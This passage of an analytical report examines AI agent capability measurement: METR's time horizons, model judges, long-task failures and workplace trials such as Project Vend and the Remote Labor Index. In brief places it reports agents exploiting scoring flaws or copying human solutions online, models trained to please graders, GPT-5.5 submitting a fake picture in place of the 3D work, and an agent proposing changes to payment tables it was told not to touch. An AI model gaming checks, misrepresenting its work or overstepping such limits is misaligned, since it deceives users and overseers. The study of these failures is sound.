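None of the AI submissions in the first study were acceptable, compared with about half in the second, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The tasks in the first study were much bigger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, against about 17 in the second. METR also told the maintainers in the second study to ignore missing tests, a flaw that alone would have ruled out all four of the submissions that passed in the first.

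Together the studies are strong evidence that automatic scores overstate how much finished work an agent delivers, but weaker evidence about training. METR explicitly doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

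If training on tests improved test scores faster than other qualities, the gap between the two scores should widen as models improve. In METR's data, it widens by about 10 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available when they came out, it widens by about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. With errors this large, the true change could easily be zero.

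The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and today's models may do better. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) notes that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the study's benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, no longer measures the coding ability of the best models. OpenAI cited badly designed tests and contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training.

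### Tasks that call for judgment

Reviewers' judgments of code can be compared with test results, but for other kinds of work the reviewer's judgment is the only check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a large contrast between these two kinds of work. Agents could rebuild complex programs without seeing the original source code, a job that would take people weeks. An agent doing this job can keep comparing its version with the original. On a set of open-ended challenges, agents were significantly weaker when success depended on strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an opponent would do.

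METR added hard-to-check tasks to its main capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

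The same article also reports that newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached a level on evaluation design that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the statement that no design was useful. Both could be true if METR set the bar at something like a competent attempt, while staff would only call a design useful if they wanted to run it. But Newsroom America doesn't say what the bar was, so the conflict remains unresolved. Either way, the models improved over the year at a task with no automatic check. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

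The philosophy result may be more important because the models were acting as judges. If they are worse than people at telling good arguments from bad ones, a developer who uses them to train another model to write philosophy will pass on their mistakes.

Human judges also pose a problem because their standards change. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years as they assessed anonymised philosophical responses and discussed AI. As the scholars got to know the systems, they increasingly recognised the systems' formal competence, but they also narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. The study is small, and its results could mean that the scholars unfairly raised their standards or that long exposure taught them to see a shallowness they had missed at first. In either case, a model could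 improve while its marks from such judges stayed the same, which can't happen with a fixed answer key.

### Is the gap closing?

Developers can train a model without a perfect check by breaking a vague standard into specific questions, called a rubric, and basing the reward on the share of them that an answer satisfies. METR's reviewers did something similar in 2025, when they checked each submission for a working core function, adequate tests, documentation, formatting and general code quality. If a developer weighted all five equally, a submission that satisfied four would earn 0.8. Under an "acceptable or not" rule, it would earn zero, as would every other attempt in the group, and the model would learn nothing.

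A second model can answer the rubric's questions. It works in seconds and can grade thousands of answers at once, so it meets the speed and scale conditions that human experts can't. It is still unclear whether its grades reflect the answers' real quality. METR wrote in 2025 that if model judges can provide useful rewards for messier work, the gap between METR's automatic and human scores is less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

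Skills may also transfer between tasks. A model that learns to notice contradictions and backtrack in mathematics might do the same in a market study, even if it was never rewarded for market studies. This is at least compatible with the remark in the interview with Geoffrey Irving that reinforcement learning now works well beyond strictly verifiable tasks.

METR's patches provide a little evidence on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure, so progress on checkable tasks evidently doesn't rule out progress elsewhere. But OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 (61 patches against 63), and its code quality was substantially worse. If good style came automatically with the ability to pass tests, the two models should have been closer in quality. Quality seems more likely to depend on what each developer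 trains for, though two models are too few to establish that.

The main objection to using AI models as judges is that training exploits their errors. Suppose a judge's errors vary as widely as the true quality of the answers and are unrelated to it. If both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average, and the other point is the judge's error. Training repeatedly makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it reinforces whatever leads the judge to overrate answers as well as whatever makes them good. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can therefore do badly on answers from a model that has been trained for weeks to raise its scores from that judge.

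In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

Rubrics help only with the flaws that somebody thought to list. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that people underestimate how many flaws escape notice. Its example is everyday products, most of which, it argues, would turn out on thorough research to be worse than they could be in ways that clearly matter to their owners. Manufacturers have no reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't notice them. The essay attributes the opposing view, that such cases are the exception, to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If a careful judge can see most serious flaws, better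 judges will gradually close the performance gap. Otherwise, training will produce work that looks better and better while the hidden flaws remain.

AI systems also exploit graders that aren't models. In METR's 2025 study, some agents found the human solution online, so METR excluded those runs. A programmer can usually close a loophole like that once someone spots it, but it's much harder to list every way an AI might flatter the reader of its essay.

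A developer can at least watch for the problem by keeping some human judgments out of training. If the judge's scores keep rising while blind human reviewers see no improvement, the model is probably learning to score well with the judge rather than to do better work. Human review takes time, so *Benchmarking real work* suggests collecting the judgments from engineers as they work. An engineer saves a copy of the project and a rough description of the task before starting. Afterward, an AI system turns the description into precise requirements and a list of conditions for a model judge, and an agent attempts the same task from the saved copy. Because the engineer has just solved the problem, they can grade the agent, or check the judge's verdict on it, much faster than a stranger could.

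## How long a task can AI complete?

A task can be easy to check but too long for an agent to finish. AISI's map lists METR's benchmark as its first indicator for long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take the expert two hours.

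### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR used for most of 2026, contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five, so a single slow attempt matters less. A typical task gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate.

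Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, each scored as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and they correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The formula that METR gives in a research note from March 2026 is equivalent to

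p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The fitting program chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth.

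Some of the tasks are variants of one another. METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so 16 variants count as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR uses the time a task takes people only as a measure of its difficulty. It rejects the common reading that a 12-hour horizon means an agent can work by itself for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

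METR regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a team could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

The human times also come from people METR hires who know the field but are new to the project. METR thinks they probably take longer than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do everything an experienced programmer gets done in two hours, let alone what a lawyer does in that time.

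### From one hour to the edge of the test

In METR's first published estimates, in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Within a year, the highest estimate was 12 times as long.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
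| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours | Too close to the limit of the test |

The figures down to Opus 4.5 come from METR's release of the 228-task suite in January 2026. In March, METR fixed an error in its curve fitting. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the entries for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be a little high. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the fix.

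From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days, or grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Growth looks faster over more recent periods. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days (nearly sevenfold a year) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of that speed depends on the choice of tasks. The previous suite, with 170 tasks, gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. When METR changed the suite, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall.

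By early 2026 METR was also running out of tasks hard enough for the models. It needs plenty of tasks that an agent fails to locate the point where the agent fails half the time, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. None of the suite's tasks is longer than 30 hours, yet Lee reports that the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed publicly that the Opus 4.6 estimate was extremely noisy. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, but Lee points out that the noise made it impossible to tell whether progress had sped up.

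On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please!, put the model at roughly 16 hours. The true figure could have been well above that, and the test probably would not have shown it.

Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements in November 2026. Their suite includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also includes more open-ended work, such as evaluation design, on which models still did poorly. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023 and much shorter than METR's figure for the whole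 period since 2019.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

In a 2025 blog post announcing the measure, which has the same title as the paper, METR observed that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. This could happen because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99^100). Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that chance to about 61%.

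The number of steps at which such an agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task it can handle. This may partly explain why horizons have grown so quickly, since developers could keep doubling them just by repeatedly halving the error rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model in which an AI agent has a constant failure rate. For every minute that a task would take a person, the agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake, however much of the task it has already completed. Its chance of completing two stretches of work is therefore the product of its chances of completing each one. This gives the exponential function p = e^(−λt), where p is the chance of completing the task, t is the time the task would take a person, and λ is the failure rate.

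The chance of success is 50% when t is ln 2 / λ, or 0.693/λ, and 80% when t is ln 1.25 / λ, or 0.223/λ. Dividing the second length by the first cancels λ, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every agent. The 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life, so a task twice as long has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has a 12.5% chance.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared an exponential curve with METR's on a set of mathematical programming problems. According to the paper, METR's curve is a convenient shape that isn't based on any theory of how a model's reasoning breaks down. Both curves gave horizons of similar size and ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the ranking can't settle whether the failure rate is constant. The ratio of the two horizons is a better test.

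Claude Opus 4.6 clearly fails that test. Its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, from which the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes. The corrected data in METR's March note imply about 1 hour 10 minutes (the note reports 1 hour 16 minutes, after an adjustment that raised the figure by 9%). The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore about 0.10, less than a third of what the model predicts. Opus 4.5 had a similar ratio of 0.09 on the older suite, based on the horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes (50%) and 27 minutes (80%) reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

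For Opus 4.6, these two horizons correspond to a β of about 0.6. The table compares the resulting curve with the prediction of a constant failure rate.

| Length of task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 6 hours | 71% | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 48 hours | 6% | About 30% |

The last row is only an extrapolation, because it lies beyond the longest task in the suite. But the rows above it clearly show that the agent does worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and better on long ones.

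The most likely reason is that tasks that take people the same amount of time differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when the model's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of them on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of the six runs on a task had been an independent coin toss, about 3% of tasks (2 in 64) would have had the same result on every run, instead of two-thirds.

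Mixing easy and hard tasks lowers the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour for some agent, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Each group has a ratio of 0.32. Together, they have an 80% horizon of about 43 minutes, because by then the agent is failing many of the hard tasks. The 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours, because the agent still passes nearly all of the easy ones. The ratio for the mixture is 0.15, although the failure rate is constant within each group.

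Part of the gap probably comes from how METR fits the curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed trivial tasks. Under METR's formula, such failures are nearly impossible for a strong model, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. To test the effect, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though METR had only turned failures into passes. In the altered data, the 80% horizon is a little under a quarter of the 50% horizon.

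Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because they cause some short tasks to be counted as long and some long tasks as short. METR's rough correction for these errors gives horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. The true ratio for Opus 4.6 is therefore probably less extreme than 0.10, though neither correction brings it up to 0.32. Mythos Preview may be closer to 0.32. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would be a quarter of 16 hours, but METR warned about numbers like the 16 hours.

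An agent that succeeds half the time may fail at random or fail consistently on particular tasks, and the difference matters when deciding whether to run it again after a failure. If every attempt is independent and has a 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 88% of the time. If a third of tasks always pass, a third always fail and the rest pass half the time, three attempts would succeed on only 63% of tasks, and further attempts could not raise that above 67%. In the second case, splitting up a failed task or giving it to a person would help more than retrying repeatedly.

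### Where long runs go wrong

A time horizon gives the length at which an agent starts to fail, but two studies from 2026 examined what happens during the task. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) gave seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) simple but very repetitive work. The models had to do sums line by line, sort short lists of identifiers, look up code words or rearrange tables. The documents ranged from about 4,000 to about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and output combined.

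Average accuracy was 62.8% lower on the longest documents than on the shortest. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% of records correct to 55%. It got every record right in only 41 of the 240 longest documents.

If the chance of an error on each record had been constant, the share of correct records would have been the same at every length, and only the chance of a perfect document would have fallen. So these models made mistakes at a higher rate in long documents, as well as having more opportunities to make them.

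The models seemed mainly to lose their place. On the sorting task, they often wrote lists that were in the right order but contained the wrong identifiers, which suggests that they could still sort but were no longer reading the right line. Numbering the records helped so much that models did better with numbered records in scrambled order than with unnumbered records in the correct order. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering every item, saving the output in chunks and dividing the work into smaller units.

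But METR wouldn't count any of this as a long task, because someone could divide it up. The researchers also told the models not to think, switched off their reasoning where possible, and left out the leading closed models, which often declined the work or stopped early. The results are good evidence that a large context window doesn't guarantee careful work throughout, but much weaker evidence about an agent that reasons, keeps notes and runs a program to do the sorting.

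Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, studied agents that did have to plan. They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so an agent that repeats a failed action does not make the task longer.

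Success rates for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet held up fairly well over the first few extensions, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks. Robot tasks got much harder with almost any extra step. In the other three domains, the two models performed about equally badly after the drop.

On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, doubling the length of a task from 12 hours lowers the success rate by only about 10 percentage points, which seems inconsistent with a sudden drop. The two results are compatible if METR's curve is flat because it averages over very different tasks. Wang and colleagues lengthened the same kinds of task within each domain, so differences between tasks did less to obscure the point at which an agent failed. An employer automating one kind of work may therefore see success rates fall much more steeply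 with task length than they do on METR's curve.

To find out why the agents failed, Wang and colleagues used an AI judge to sort failed runs into seven categories. Planning errors were prominent. For example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. Other agents forgot a restriction that was still in their context window, so a larger window wouldn't have prevented the error. A user told one agent never to touch the payments tables, but it later proposed deleting an index from them as part of a clean-up.

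The labels are uncertain. On a trial set of 40 failures, two human experts agreed moderately well (0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the AI judge agreed with one human at 0.84. The judge may have learned to follow one person's reading of ambiguous cases.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these problems, and that agents need better planning, memory and checks during a run. Their examples are good evidence for such checks. The evidence for their prediction about larger models is weaker, because the main comparison covers only two models, both from 2025, and can't show how the failures change as models improve. In the following months, METR recorded newer models completing far longer tasks, though its results don't separate the effects of better models and better scaffolds.

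### Objections to the measure

Because there are few long tasks, a handful of them can greatly change the highest horizons. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR responds to the general objection that its confidence intervals already account for the choice of tasks, which it says is the largest source of uncertainty. It also added longer tasks in January and November 2026 to address the shortage.

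Critics also object to the human baseline. Witkin argues that METR relies on an exceedingly small and biased sample of its peers. METR says it hires skilled professionals, mostly from leading universities, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. That answers doubts about their competence, but a small group of such people may still be unrepresentative.

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks measured as longest are probably shorter than they appear, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

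Unlike the previous correction, accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons. METR takes its times only from people who succeeded, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failures increases the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

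The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. That makes sense because if every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, and the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, and public data can't rule this out.

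METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount, which might not hold even if the human times were perfect. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used data from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. They found a roughly straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

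METR's estimates for leading models passed through that stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the growth in those years may overstate how much the models improved. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that no measure of AI has steps of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, which makes it hard to say whether AI ability itself is growing exponentially. METR concedes much of this. In its March note, it calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how difficult a task is for models. It lists modelling the two separately as a possible improvement, but expects that the results would probably stay within the existing confidence intervals.

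The most practical objection is that the tasks are mainly software tasks and are unusually tidy. Witkin points to differences from ordinary work that METR itself had listed. For example, none of the tasks involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or have serious consequences for mistakes. METR agrees that real work is messier. In follow-up research it found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's researchers work in one of the fields closest to METR's tasks, yet OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed only 46% of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6, a model from eight months earlier, has about a 70% chance of completing a three-hour task.

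## Why do AI systems do worse in real workplaces than in tests?

In May 2025, when the best model's time horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI asked why AI hadn't taken over more of the work that takes people less than an hour. Most emails take less time than that, yet billions of people still write their own. Slow adoption may explain some of this, but there is a similar gap among people who use AI all day, including OpenAI's own researchers.

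AISI classified this gap under "complex environments", where other people and unexpected obstacles get in the way. Test designers usually remove those difficulties on purpose.

### What makes work messy

METR, for example, designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so they are fair to people and agents. By contrast, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, from Second Thoughts, gives the example of planning a child's summer activities. The planner has to find out what the child likes, check which camps have places, fit the dates around other families and caregivers, and chase anyone who hasn't replied. None of these steps is hard, but an agent that finds the best camp in town still fails if it never asks which week the grandparents are visiting.

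METR tried to measure this kind of difficulty in the paper that introduced the time horizon, later retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper lists 16 "messiness" factors that tend to make real tasks harder than test tasks. The table groups some of them by the kind of trouble they cause.

| Source of trouble | Examples of METR's factors |
|---|---|
| Other people | The work needs coordination in real time; an opponent can exploit poor choices |
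| Change and novelty | The environment changes by itself; the situation is unfamiliar |
| Scarcity and costly mistakes | A resource is limited; some mistakes are irreversible; starting again is difficult |
| Missing context | The agent has to look for information; nobody has spelled out how they will judge the result |

METR's researchers counted how many of 16 factors each of their longer tasks had. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

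Among tasks that take people equally long, each additional messiness factor lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. Messiness also slows people down, but the human times already include that, so it seems to hinder agents more than it hinders people. If each further factor had the same effect, agents' success rate would be about 55 points lower on a task with ten factors than on METR's average task. None of METR's tasks was that messy, so this is a guess, but it suggests how an agent could have a long time horizon and still be little use for writing a research paper.

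METR also found that agents improved at similar rates on its messier and tidier tasks. This suggests that messiness lowers agents' performance without slowing their improvement. But even the messier tasks were tidy compared with those in an ordinary office, so the finding may not apply to much real work.

More recent evidence concerns missing context. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, 91 tasks drawn from projects that would take weeks. An agent has to gather the information it needs from thousands of files, including Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

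### Running a shop

AISI's first example of a field test is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, while people did the physical work. It started with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800.

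According to Anthropic's account, much of the trouble came from the customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. They talked the model into discounts. After one of them asked for a tungsten cube, the model stocked a range of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree with people. That willingness would help in most tests, where the person giving instructions isn't also trying to get a bargain.

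In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase of its shop experiment. It had switched to newer models, added software that showed the agent what each item had cost, and required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but the agent could still be misled. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price until someone pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. Anthropic changed the model and the scaffold together, so the improvement doesn't show which change mattered more.

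AI Village, AISI's other example, gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat. In their first project, also in the spring of 2025, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in a month. Members of the public could watch and send them advice, so the agents weren't solely responsible for their successes or failures.

Agents have become much better at the parts of a business that can be done on a computer. In November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* described telling Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning. It wrote the first issues using public agendas from 201 city and county governments, along with a marketing plan. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could hardly have done that. But earning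 the $20,000 depends on whether sales reps will pay, and they might haggle, complain or ignore the emails, much as Anthropic's employees did.

### When the other side hangs up

Meta's personal agent, Muse, can telephone US businesses to book appointments or ask for quotes. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam summarises a September 2026 Reuters report about Meta employees trying the feature. An insurance company repeatedly hung up on one employee's agent when it recognised that the caller was an AI. Meta then gave half of its employees a "human concierge" option, which let Muse pass a call to a trained contractor.

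In Meta's tests, human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time. Calls by the AI alone succeeded less often, but the report gives no figure. A better model might not close this gap completely, because a business that refuses to talk to machines will hang up however capable the model is. Meta's employees also worried that handing calls over to human contractors would give them private information by mistake.

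Google also relied on human callers to support Duplex, its system for booking restaurants and appointments. In 2019, about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller, and people had to step in on 15% of the rest. The AI handled about 64% of calls by itself, even though Google had limited it to a few narrow kinds of conversation.

Websites can also cause problems. When TechCrunch asked Perplexity's shopping agent to buy toothpaste in 2024, the first attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and the second took eight hours. The agent seemed to rely on information from the retailer's website that didn't match what was on the shelves.

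### Work that a client would accept

A shop or a phone call is a single case that is hard to repeat under the same conditions. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale AI, is easier to repeat. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

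At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By June 2026 the top score was only 4.17%, and in Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI said not to expect a rapid jump. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported such a jump soon afterwards.

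| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the previous leader) | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's score amounts to 38 projects out of 240. Some of the increase probably came from a better scaffold. Each of the three new models had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. It didn't publish scores for the same model with and without the critic, so how much the critic contributed to the increase is unknown.

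Sehwag says the remaining failures occur because agents can complete parts of a project but rarely all of it. If an agent designs a beautiful window with the wrong dimensions, the client won't pay for it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed.

Anyone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the fake. To catch it, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and agents still operate such programs badly. The Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge was too lenient. The center had adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure.

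The Center for AI Safety also tested whether agents did worse on projects that had taken the freelancers longer, and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly. Agents may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. So although human time is a useful guide to difficulty within software engineering, it seems to be a poor one across remote work in general.

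In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho also tried to hand over several of his work tasks to AI. It failed all of them, according to notes Epoch AI published. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first but had so many problems of style and fact that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI browser, copied part of an article to Epoch's newsletter but then had trouble with the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of managing the whole copying job by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of writing a publishable article.

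Epoch later turned the idea into a regular test. It gives models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades their work by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the October results, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models tested in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task.

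A model can average 82% on partial credit and still complete few tasks in full. Suppose it has an 82% chance of meeting each requirement of a task, independently of the others. It will meet all the requirements only about 14% of the time if there are ten, and about 2% of the time if there are 20. This may also be why the best model on AA-Briefcase completely satisfied so few clients. The pattern suggests that acceptance rates could rise steeply once models get slightly better at each requirement, as scores on the Remote Labor Index did in mid-2026.

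The November test also shows that a benchmark average may be a poor guide to how a model performs in a particular workplace. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Zvi suggests this is because Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. Benchmark questions usually make that clear. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would, but on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to see what needed fixing.

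### What AI companies see among their own staff

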